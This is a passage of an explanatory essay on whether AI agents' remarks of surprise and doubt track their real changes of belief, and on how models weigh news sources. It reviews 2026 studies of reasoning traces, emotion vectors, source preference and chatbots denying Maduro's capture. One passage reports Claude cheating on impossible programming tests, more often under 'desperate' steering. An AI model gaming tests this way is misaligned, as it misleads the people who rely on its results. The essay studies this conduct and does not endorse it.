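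AutoDiscovery then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Beta distributions, which is about 5.7 nats in this example. A rise in the model's credence in the hypothesis from 7/32 could produce at most 1.5 nats, even if the model became certain. The larger figure measures a change in the estimate of how often the model answers "true". Collecting more answers would increase it even if the proportions stayed the same, so it is not the Bayesian surprise of the model's credence.

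However, the size of the divergence does not affect the original search. A hypothesis earns a reward of 1 if the mean belief reaches or crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis with 6 "true" answers beforehand therefore needs at least 24 afterwards to earn the reward. The system searches for reversals of opinion, and a large change that stays on one side of 0.5 earns no reward.

To choose what to test next, AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and the model proposes new hypotheses after reading the findings on the branch above. The system picks a branch by the score

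score(H) = R(H) / N(H) + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

R(H) is the number of surprising findings at or below H, N(H) is the number of visits to that part of the tree, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited. The search also limits the number of children per node, raising the limit as visits increase, so that it does not expand one node indefinitely. At the end, a clustering step removes hypotheses that mean the same thing.

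Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. The number of surprising hypotheses it found was 5% to 29% higher than for other search methods with the same reward, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, the system's advantage over a greedy search disappeared.

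People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject also assessed hypotheses from four datasets. Of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery classed as surprising, 67% surprised the assessors too. The figure was only 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model, asked directly, called surprising. It was 15% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model called interesting, and 21% when it rewarded those the model called useful.

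The difference between 67% and 11% suggests that a model's measured change of belief and its answer to a direct question about surprise can identify very different hypotheses as surprising. One possible reason is that a model may call a strange-sounding hypothesis surprising even though it correctly expects the hypothesis to fail. The human comparison is limited because the questionnaire covered how strongly people believed each hypothesis, whether it would be useful and whether it was interesting, but not whether the result surprised them. The 67% therefore probably measures how often their beliefs conflicted with the result.

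A set of changes dated February 2026 explains why the system pools the two sets of answers. GPT-4o had a credence of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After the model read 25 facts for and 25 against, its credence fell to 0.51, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it had ignored its earlier belief. Pooling raises the credence to 0.74, about halfway between 0.51 and 0.96. If the facts balanced, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence should have stayed at 0.96. Pooling therefore makes the credence less volatile but does not make it follow Bayes' rule.

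In the same revision, they replaced the true-or-false answers with five categories, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and added an option to abstain. The categories should reduce the bias described earlier towards the more likely answer. They also replaced the divergence with the change in the mean belief. The new reward is simpler, but it is the same for a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 as for a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, even though the second has about four times the Bayesian surprise.

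### Carrying beliefs forward

AutoDiscovery measures the model's belief before each test as though the model had learned nothing from earlier tests. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues objected in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026) that this counts some findings as surprising when earlier ones already implied them. For example, after finding that one variable falls as another rises, the system can test the same relation in a subgroup and be rewarded again for much the same finding.

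To check the objection, experts in neuroscience and social science judged 50 hypotheses in each field alongside the five earlier findings most similar to each. The experts changed their beliefs in about half the cases. They judged the earlier findings informative for 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, and for 8 of the 32 in social science.

As a remedy, the system retrieves the 25 most similar earlier findings before each new test and includes them in the prompt that elicits the model's belief. The test result counts as surprising only if it changes the mean belief by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, this reduced the average number of surprises from 85.1 to 53.3. Including every earlier finding reduced the number slightly less and cost more.

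Agarwal and colleagues describe 37.5% of the original surprises as spurious, but this is a net figure. Retrieval removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. If most earlier hypotheses had failed, a model that saw those results might also lower its credence in any new hypothesis, whatever its subject, which could account for some of the reduction. That could be sensible, but it would not mean that the earlier findings implied the new result. Retrieving findings at random would help separate the two explanations.

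Changing the reward alone made almost no difference to the search. The search improved when the system also skipped hypotheses on which earlier findings had moved the model's belief by more than 0.2, preferred hypotheses unlike those it had tested, and removed duplicates as it went. Together these changes produced about 41 more surprises per run than the original search, an increase of 30.6%. Removing duplicates during the original search produced about half of that gain. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the new method may discard hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears.

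The same objection applies to any test of an agent's remarks that measures its earlier credence in a fresh conversation instead of a copy of the transcript. A result may then seem to change the agent's beliefs a lot, even though the transcript had already made that result likely.

### What ordinary phrases would have to match

"Unexpected" should correspond to high excess surprise, calculated over outcomes that matter to the task. Under surprisal alone, every lottery draw would count as unexpected, and under token surprisal, an unusual synonym would too. An agent that had given a test a 0.8 probability of passing could accurately call a failure unexpected, whatever it then concluded about its repair.

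When an agent writes "This changes my view," Bayesian surprise about the relevant claim should be high. Bayesian surprise doesn't show whether the agent's credence rose or fell, so a researcher must check that separately. An agent can also truthfully write that a failure was unexpected but doesn't change its view, for instance if the test often fails for unrelated reasons.

"That is odd" is an apt remark when an observation is unusually improbable under every explanation the agent is considering. Suppose a test stops with an error in an unrelated module, and this error had a probability of 0.01 whether or not the repair was correct. The error has a surprisal of 6.6 bits but produces no Bayesian surprise about the repair, because it gives the agent no reason to change its credence that the repair is correct. The error may still lead the agent to consider a new explanation, such as a shortage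 of memory. A researcher who tracked only the credence in the repair would miss this and might dismiss the remark as empty.

Wang and colleagues criticise Bayesian surprise on similar grounds. They argue that finding the unusually long-lived J particle would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans, because they already had so many observations. That seems right for beliefs about typical lifespans, but the discovery should have made physicists much more confident that an unknown kind of particle existed.

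An improbable observation can also suggest that circumstances have changed. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure of this called the Bayes Factor surprise, which divides the probability of an observation under the agent's original belief by its probability under the current one. Suppose a server has answered reliably for hours, and the agent now gives a timeout and a garbled reply a probability of 0.01 each. Before it knew anything about the server, it would have given the timeout 0.2 and the garbled reply 0.01. The two events have the same surprisal, but the ratio is 20 for the timeout and 1 for the garbled reply, so only the timeout is evidence that the server has changed.

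The word "surprising" could match any of these quantities, and some experiments can't show which. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises with the other, because any reaction that tracks one also tracks the other. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are equal when the claim being measured is that the observation will occur. If an agent's credence that a test will fail is 0.2 and the test fails, both are 2.32 bits. So an experiment that compares the agent's words only with its predictions of test results can't show whether "surprising" tracks improbability or a change of belief. It would need observations for which the two measures differ, such as the error in the unrelated module.

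## Whether expressions of surprise follow changes of belief

Even if an agent's remarks of surprise match one of these quantities, such as excess surprise, the match doesn't explain why the agent makes them. Suppose a test fails and the agent writes, "That's surprising." At least three hypotheses could explain the remark:

- Report: the failure changed the model's credence, and the change led the model to write the remark.
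- Cause: the model wrote the remark first, and the remark then helped to change its credence.
- Imitation: the model wrote the remark because people often write such things after a failed test, whatever its own credence was.

The cause hypothesis is plausible because a model's output becomes part of its input. Once the text contains "Wait, that can't be right", a search for a mistake is a likely continuation, and the search may turn up a reason to change the answer. The imitation hypothesis is the explanation that nobody could rule out for Gemini 3's apology to Karpathy. The hypotheses make different predictions:

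| Observation or experiment | Report | Cause | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Credence moves before the remark | Credence moves after the remark | No particular order |
| A researcher changes the credence but not the text | Remarks change | Remarks stay the same | Remarks stay the same |
| A researcher inserts or deletes a remark | Credence stays the same | Credence changes | Credence stays the same |
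| A test fails, as the agent expected | No remark of surprise | Either | A remark, if people usually make one |

More than one hypothesis can be true, since an expression of surprise might report one change of belief and help cause another. Timing alone also can't show whether the expression is a report or an imitation, because the same event can change the agent's credence and independently make the agent likely to express surprise.

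### A representation of improbable tokens

To report that an observation was surprising, a model needs some internal record of how improbable it was. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a record for single tokens in Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the model's activations at layer 21, grouped them by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, from expected tokens to improbable ones.

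They then steered the model towards each average and measured the entropy of its next prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Steering towards the averages for improbable tokens raised the entropy, and steering towards those for expected tokens lowered it. The activations also contained a representation of the entropy itself, but when they steered along it towards targets from 0 to 0.93 nats, the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

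In another experiment, G. and Lindsey left the activations alone and changed the text. They added one token to a fixed passage, chosen from 20 different places in the model's ranking of likely continuations, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The result approximately followed

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the surprisal of the added token, H is the entropy before it, ΔH is the change in entropy, and S − H is the token's excess surprise. The sensitivity a was similar for web text and chat prompts. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative when the post-trained model was about to answer a user. In that setting, the model became more certain about the next token even when the added token was exactly as improbable as expected.

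These experiments concern surprise at a token, which can differ from surprise at a fact. A token can be improbable even when the agent expected the news. Conversely, an agent could read that a list contains 20 customers, find nothing improbable in the sentence, and discover that there are 21 only when it counts them. G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts and note that they did not test agents, whose context alternates between their own text and large amounts of tool output.

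### Explicit reports use another route

G. and Lindsey also examined the model's reports that something in its own answer was out of place. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer a question and then say whether researchers had written the beginning. In one case the user asked the model to think of a food, and the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is".

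For five topics where the model reliably detected such insertions, it gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored information about the user's open question with information from a question that asked for the inserted topic, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had freely chosen its own topic, replacing the stored question with one about a different topic made it falsely claim that researchers had written its opening. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though the replacement had to come at different points in the text.

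The replacement worked even after the model had finished answering and was about to analyse its answer. By then it had already processed the inserted words, so any surprise at them had come earlier. The model seems to have compared its answer with the question only when it had to judge the answer.

G. and Lindsey tested whether this comparison used the surprisal representation by splitting the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the surprisal and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore represent a token as improbable and later report, correctly, that something was out of place, without using that representation to produce the report. But the verdict was about who wrote the text, so a spontaneous remark about a failed test might still use the surprisal representation.

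### Remarks and belief shifts during reasoning

Reasoning traces contain many remarks such as "Wait" and "Oh, I see now", which often accompany a change of mind. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these remarks with a measure of the model's belief at each step. The models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss 120B, answered four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

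Their probe used the activations up to a given point in the trace to estimate how likely the model was to end with each of the four answers. It combined information from many tokens because the activations at a single token were not enough. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for an ordinary linear probe. A probe of the same design trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the original probe was probably reading the answer from the model rather than solving the questions itself.

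Separately, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read the traces and marked three kinds of remark: backtracking ("No, that's wrong"), realisations ("I just realized") and reconsiderations ("Hmm", "But wait"). Boppana and colleagues classed an answer as highly confident if the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

| Model, on MMLU | Highly confident answers | Remarks per step, highly confident | Remarks per step, others |
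|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such remarks occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large belief shifts. Their figures show only that the remarks were about twice as frequent per step when the model was less sure. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 remarks per step, which implies that its highly confident answers contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the remarks.

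The comparison also doesn't separate changes of belief from steady uncertainty. An answer on which the probe stayed at 70% throughout would fall into the less confident group. All three hypotheses could explain why remarks are more common when the model is less confident, since people also write "hmm" more often when a question is hard.

The model's text and the probe changed together in one example but not in another. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the other answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four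 options three times while the probe's reading did not change.

### Which comes first

If remarks reflect changes of belief, they should come soon after those changes. To test this, Boppana and colleagues defined a belief shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. There was little or no sign that shifts followed remarks. On GPQA-Diamond, however, reconsiderations were no more common after shifts.

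The results for gpt-oss are harder to interpret. Boppana and colleagues write in the main text that its remarks tended to precede shifts on both sets of questions, which would favour the cause hypothesis. But in their appendix, they report that on MMLU reconsiderations also tended to follow shifts, appearing in 59% of the stretches that began with a shift and 35% of those without one. On GPQA-Diamond, remarks were less common after shifts. Changing the size of shift or the number of steps altered the results substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that remarks and shifts have no simple relationship in time.

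Even on the favourable figures, a reconsideration would be only weak evidence of a recent shift. Reconsiderations appear in 59% of stretches that began with a shift and 35% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. If one stretch in ten began with a shift, seeing a reconsideration would raise the probability of a shift from 10% to about 16%. A reader who relied on reconsiderations would also miss the shift in 41% of the stretches that began with one.

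The probe measures only belief about the final answer, which may explain some of the inconsistency. GPQA-Diamond questions often take several steps of calculation. A model that notices a wrong sign halfway through may write "wait" and correct it without changing which answer it favours. Its belief about the intermediate result would have changed, but the probe would not detect that change. Belief in the final answer may also build gradually on hard questions, without moving 20 points in a single step.

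Evidence that remarks come before changes of belief has another weakness. The probe reads the activations for the remark along with everything before it, and "wait" is a useful clue that the model may change its answer. A probe trained to predict the final answer could learn to lower its confidence after such words. Its prediction would then shift just after each remark, even if the model's assessment of the options had stayed the same.

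A researcher could reduce this problem by cutting off the trace immediately before and after a remark and making the model answer at each point. Boppana and colleagues used such forced answers to measure when models settle on an answer, but their timing analysis relied on the probe. The researcher could then continue from two copies of the trace, one with the remark and one without, to see whether the remark affected the model's later beliefs.

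### Whether a change of course improves the answer

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, asked whether such moments lead to better answers. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn rewards, and tested saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, as training progressed. Their definition of an "aha" moment therefore applies to a problem and a checkpoint, not to one remark in one trace. Checkpoint k has an "aha" moment on a problem if all of these hold:

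1. P_i(correct) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i.
2. P_i(shift) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i.
3. P_k(correct | shift) − P_k(correct) > δ₃.

A shift here is a change of reasoning strategy partway through a trace, and δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are thresholds the researchers choose. In words, earlier versions of the model nearly always failed the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, but the current version does better when it changes strategy than on average.

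The tests covered cryptic crossword clues, 500 mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. At each checkpoint, a model attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, and the study produced over a million traces. A filter excluded traces without phrases such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o then identified the shifts in the remaining traces. On the mathematics problems, its judgements agreed well with those of a majority of human raters, with a score of 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

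Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces overall, and formal "aha" moments in 1.79%. For the main model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. This comparison is misleading, because about five in six of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed strategy or not. The results for each task vary much more:

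| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

Some of these differences could also arise because the problems on which models change strategy differ from those they solve directly. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, answers with a shift were about 8 percentage points less accurate in mathematics. In crosswords they were 3 points more accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that shifts accompany worse answers is therefore good for mathematics and weak for the other two tasks.

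Lower accuracy after a change of strategy isn't evidence against the report hypothesis, because an agent can accurately report a mistaken change of belief. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe such shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning, but an agent could still report that instability accurately.

The two studies also count different things. Boppana and colleagues found a remark in about one of every 26 steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, so a long trace would contain several. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only changes of strategy. Their paper gives two incompatible rates for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, at most 0.25% of traces and 4.96%. Both rates are low enough to suggest that most uses of "wait" don't introduce a new approach, although the two studies used different questions.

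### Uncertainty and prompted reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared shifts with the entropy of the model's token predictions, averaged over each answer. If a change of course reflected uncertainty, shifts should be more common when entropy is high. For each standard deviation of extra entropy, the odds of a shift roughly doubled in crosswords and rose by about 19% in Rush Hour, but fell by about 42% in mathematics. Average token entropy is a poor measure of credence, however, because, like token surprisal, it also depends on wording.

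Their last experiment provides some evidence for the cause hypothesis. After the model had answered each problem, they asked it again with an added sentence that began, "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of math answers, 50,574 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points in crosswords and 0.01 points in Rush Hour.

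Random variation alone should have produced about as many changes in each direction, so something about the second pass helped. But the added sentence was tested only on a second attempt, so the gain may come partly from having another attempt. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence, such as "Please answer the question", would help to separate the two effects. The researchers also wrote the sentence themselves, so the result shows that a call to reconsider can improve a model's answers, but not that the model's own remarks have this effect. In mathematics, spontaneous shifts went with lower accuracy.

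### Surprise as an emotion concept

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including surprise. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experienced it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They call the resulting direction in the activations an emotion vector. The vector for "surprised" makes tokens such as "shock" and "stun" more likely.

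In one test conversation, a user asks the model to find the payment terms in "the contract I attached", but there is no attachment. Activation of the "surprised" vector is very low during the user's message and rises sharply in the reasoning trace, on phrases such as "However", "I don't see" and "There's no file". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond broadly to situations where assumptions turn out to be false.

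This example is closer to surprise at a fact than anything in G. and Lindsey's experiments. No token in the user's sentence is improbable, but the claim it makes is surprising because it is false. However, the example doesn't measure the model's credence that there was a contract. By the end of the user's message, the model had enough information to notice that the contract was missing. Either the model worked this out only while reasoning, or it already represented the absence and the vector's activation rose when the model put the problem into words. Estimating the model's credence at each token would distinguish between these explanations.

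Other results in the study suggest that emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few phrases the model will write. Sofroniew and colleagues found no vector that tracked a lasting emotional state of the assistant. The model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters in stories, and they seem to come largely from pretraining. One would expect this if the model learned about surprise from accounts of surprised people.

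A model that learned to express surprise by imitating people could still make remarks that depend on its credences. It may have learned that people express surprise when their expectations fail, and apply that rule to its own expectations. It could instead apply the rule to the expectations an ordinary person would have in its position. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by using events that the model expected and most people would not, or the reverse.

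### When emotion vectors change the words

Changing an emotion vector can also produce remarks like those in reasoning traces. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Steering the model away from "calm" made it more likely to cheat, and one trace included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The task and the test results were the same as without steering. In other traces, the "unsettled" vector was active when the model repeatedly checked the same answer and wrote that it kept second-guessing itself.

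This matters for both studies of reasoning traces, because they relied on words such as "wait" to find changes of mind. If a model's agitation affects how often it writes these words, their frequency could vary even if the evidence and the model's beliefs about the answer stayed the same. The steering may also have changed the model's credences, which Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure in this experiment.

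An internal state can also strongly affect what an agent does while barely showing in what it writes. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 70% at the highest, but in the example given, its text showed no clear sign of desperation.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) dispute the term "functional emotions", which Anthropic's researchers use for these states. They argue that a human emotion reorganises how a person processes information. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last throughout the episode. In their view, the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean, which influence the output as any other feature of the context does.

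Goldenberg and Gross don't discuss surprise, but their standard suggests a test. For several steps after an unexpected result, a surprised agent should pay more attention to the anomaly and perhaps run more checks. The rise in entropy that G. and Lindsey found would not be enough, since Goldenberg and Gross ask for more than a change in next-token probabilities. They also point out that the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, but this doesn't rule out the kind of reorganisation they describe, because the weight a network gives to each earlier token depends on its activations.

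Whichever view of emotion in language models is correct, a model's remarks of surprise would be informative about its beliefs if they depended on a representation that became active whenever an observation was improbable given the model's credences. They would be less informative if they came from a functional emotion, even a genuine one, that responded mainly to the tone of the conversation.

### Surprise without a display

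People's outward signs of surprise are also an unreliable guide to what they feel. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein et al., 2006) reports eight experiments in which events contradicted what participants had come to expect. Self-reports and behaviour indicated that most participants were surprised, but only 4% to 25% showed it in their faces, usually by only raising their eyebrows. Most participants nevertheless believed they had shown strong surprise.

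In those experiments, the researchers could compare a person's face with what the person said. An agent's text is both its display and its self-report, so a comparison requires another measure, such as a probe or the agent's later choices. The human results are also a reason to look for unexpressed surprise. An agent trained to write concise, businesslike updates may revise its beliefs sharply but report only that the test failed.

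### Testing an agent's remarks

None of these experiments compares an agent's remarks about the results of its actions with measured changes in its credence in a claim. Boppana and colleagues come closest, but their models answered multiple-choice questions without tools. An agent would be easier to study in some ways, because each tool result arrives at a known point in the text. A researcher can use copies of the transcript to estimate the agent's credence before and after the result, then check whether the original agent's next message expresses surprise.

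To test whether an agent's expressions of surprise report its beliefs or only imitate human writing, a researcher would need to vary the agent's expectations without changing the event. For example, the agent might first read a configuration file in half the runs, with settings that make a test almost certain to fail but don't say so. The test would then fail with the same error message in every run. The researcher would estimate the agent's credence in failure before each test to confirm that reading the file had changed it. If the expressions report the agent's beliefs, they should be much more common in the runs where it hadn't read the file.

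Suppose the agent calls the failure surprising in 40% of the runs in which it expected a pass and 35% of those in which it expected a failure. As evidence that the agent had expected a pass, the remark would have a likelihood ratio of 40 / 35, or about 1.14. If the figures were 40% and 2%, the ratio would be 20. The agent would still not mention surprise in 60% of the runs in which it expected a pass, but a reader could give considerable weight to the remarks it did make.

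## Credibility: how far a report should move a belief, and how far it does

An agent that writes "I doubt this" about a web page may mean that the claim is implausible or that the page is a poor guide to what is true. The second meaning concerns source reliability, which is how strongly a source's reports depend on the truth of what it reports. A forecaster who predicts rain every day will often be right in a wet country but has no reliability in this sense, because they would have made the same forecast before a dry day.

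A source's status can also affect how far an agent believes it. A government agency, a professor or the user who set the task deserves extra weight if sources of that kind are right more often. Deference is any weight beyond that. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the claim's plausibility sets the prior odds and the source's reliability sets the report's likelihood ratio, so a deferential agent uses a larger ratio than the source's record supports.

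### Judging the claim and the source together

An agent seldom knows how reliable a source is, and each report is evidence about the source as well as the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a Bayesian account in which an agent revises its credences about both together. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), Harris, Hahn and colleagues used Bayesian networks in 2016 to model experts' knowledge and trustworthiness, and tested the model against people's numerical ratings of claims.

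Suppose a web page reports that the maintainers of a popular code library withdrew it overnight. The agent's prior credence in this is 0.01, and its credence that the page is reliable is 0.8. A reliable page would make the report with a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. An unreliable page reports at random, so the probability is 0.5 either way. All these figures are invented. They leave four possibilities:

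| Claim | Page | Prior credence | Probability of the report | Product | Credence after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.0076 | 0.066 |
| True | Unreliable | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 0.009 |
| False | Reliable | 0.792 | 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.069 |
| False | Unreliable | 0.198 | 0.50 | 0.0990 | 0.857 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.1155. Adding the first two rows gives the agent's credence in the claim, about 0.07, and adding the two "reliable" rows gives its credence that the page is reliable, about 0.13. The report therefore makes the claim seven times as credible but removes most of the agent's trust in the page. If the agent had been certain of the page's reliability, the same report would have raised its credence in the claim to 0.49.

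The loss of trust depends heavily on how likely an unreliable page was to publish the same report. A reliable page had only about a 2% chance of making this report, because the claim was probably false, while an unreliable one had a 50% chance. The 50% figure is reasonable if the page was answering a yes-or-no question. But an unreliable page with thousands of stories to choose from might have had only a 1% chance of publishing this one. Then credence in the claim would rise to 0.43, and trust in the page would rise from 0.8 to 0.89. An agent that dismisses a detailed report as fake is therefore assuming that a faker was fairly likely to produce those details.

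### Several reports of the same thing

If more pages make the same report, each independent of the others and initially as trustworthy as the first, every report multiplies the claim's odds by about 8.

| Pages reporting the claim | Credence in the claim | Credence that the first page is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

By the fourth report, the agent should trust the first page more than it did at the start. Its early distrust was coherent, but remaining as distrustful would require a reason to think the pages were not independent. If all four pages had copied one article, they would count as a single report, and the credence should stay at 0.07. The articles Karpathy showed Gemini 3 had a similar weakness, since they all reached the model through him.

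An agent can also mistakenly count a claim's implausibility twice. It might lower its trust in the page to 0.13 because the claim is improbable, then use that lower trust to weigh the same report again, which would raise its credence in the claim to only 0.013. If it treated all four pages this way, its credence would end at about 0.03 instead of 0.98. It could go on dismissing good evidence indefinitely while each dismissal looked reasonable.

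### The denials of Maduro's capture

In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and removed him from the country. *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes what happened when Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, wrote that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's system did not make this mistake. When Marcus tried a couple of hours later, OpenAI had apparently fixed ChatGPT's answer.

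Barrett's question was in effect a report that the capture had happened. A model trained on older text could reasonably have given such an event a prior of 0.01, and with the other figures from the example, its credence would have risen to about 0.07. The model would then have been justified in saying that it had no record of the event and could not confirm it, but not in flatly denying it, since a denial would be wrong about one time in 13.

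The event's absence from the training text was no evidence against it. Text collected before an event can't report it, whether or not it later happens, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Perplexity's appeal to missing coverage could have been a better argument if its search was up to date. If a search misses real news of this kind only 5% of the time, and always finds nothing when there is none, an empty result would cut the credence from 0.07 to about 0.004. If it misses such news 95% of the time, an empty result would hardly change the credence. The words "as of late 2025" suggest that Perplexity's information was stale, and Marcus notes that accurate reports already existed. If so, Perplexity treated its search as more reliable than it was.

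Marcus attributes such errors to the lack of a stable world model that the system can revise. The denials fit that explanation, but they also fit a model that had a sensibly low credence and habitually sounded certain. Nobody measured the credences behind either reply. The better answers from Claude and Google show that products built on language models can avoid the error, even if a model without search cannot.

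### Preferred sources and repeated claims

To test how models weigh sources, an experimenter has to keep the plausibility of the claims constant. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did so with invented facts. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one entry, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values, A and B. The researchers then attributed each table to a fictional source and calculated

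source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

They used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first table would cancel out.

All the models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". They generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

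This ranking may be a fair guess at reliability, since a civil registry ought to know people's dates of birth. The models may also be deferring to official-sounding names. The agencies were fictional, so they had no track record to check the models' trust against.

The effect of repetition is easier to judge. Schuster and colleagues compared models' preferences when one social media report contradicted a government table with their preferences when two matching reports did.

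| Form of the second social media report | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Second copy of the table, from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |
| Second copy of the table, from the same user | 30.0 |

The first two versions contain the same information, that two users agree, so a Bayesian would respond to them equally. The third adds no evidence, because one user is repeating the same claim. The models instead responded strongly to a second copy of the table and weakly to a second user. All of them switched from the government's answer to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. They kept the government's answer when a single table named both users.

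This is a serious weakness for agents that search the web, where many pages may carry the same press release. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with a repeated table as without it. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media sources.

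Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared its answers with the source it followed when the tables conflicted. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and type of comparison, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly favoured one source when asked but followed the other. A model's stated opinion of a source therefore usually, but not always, predicts which source it will follow.

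Many of the models also failed to express doubt when they should have. One version added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, nothing in the prompt favoured either value, but eight of the 13 models still gave that option an average probability below 10%.

These results come from a multiple-choice task in which the models could not reason before answering. They show which source a model prefers, but not whether that preference has the right strength.

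### Updates from real news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news sites that have independent reliability ratings. They asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, for a number such as the share of Americans who held a certain view in 1973. They then told the model that a particular site gave a different figure, and asked for its current estimate. The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The study covered 132 sites and nearly 670,000 trials.

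A trust weight α describes how far such an estimate moves:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (site's figure − old estimate)

At α = 0 the model ignores the site, and at α = 1 it adopts the site's figure. There is a simple Bayesian value for α if the model's uncertainty and the site's errors both follow a normal distribution:

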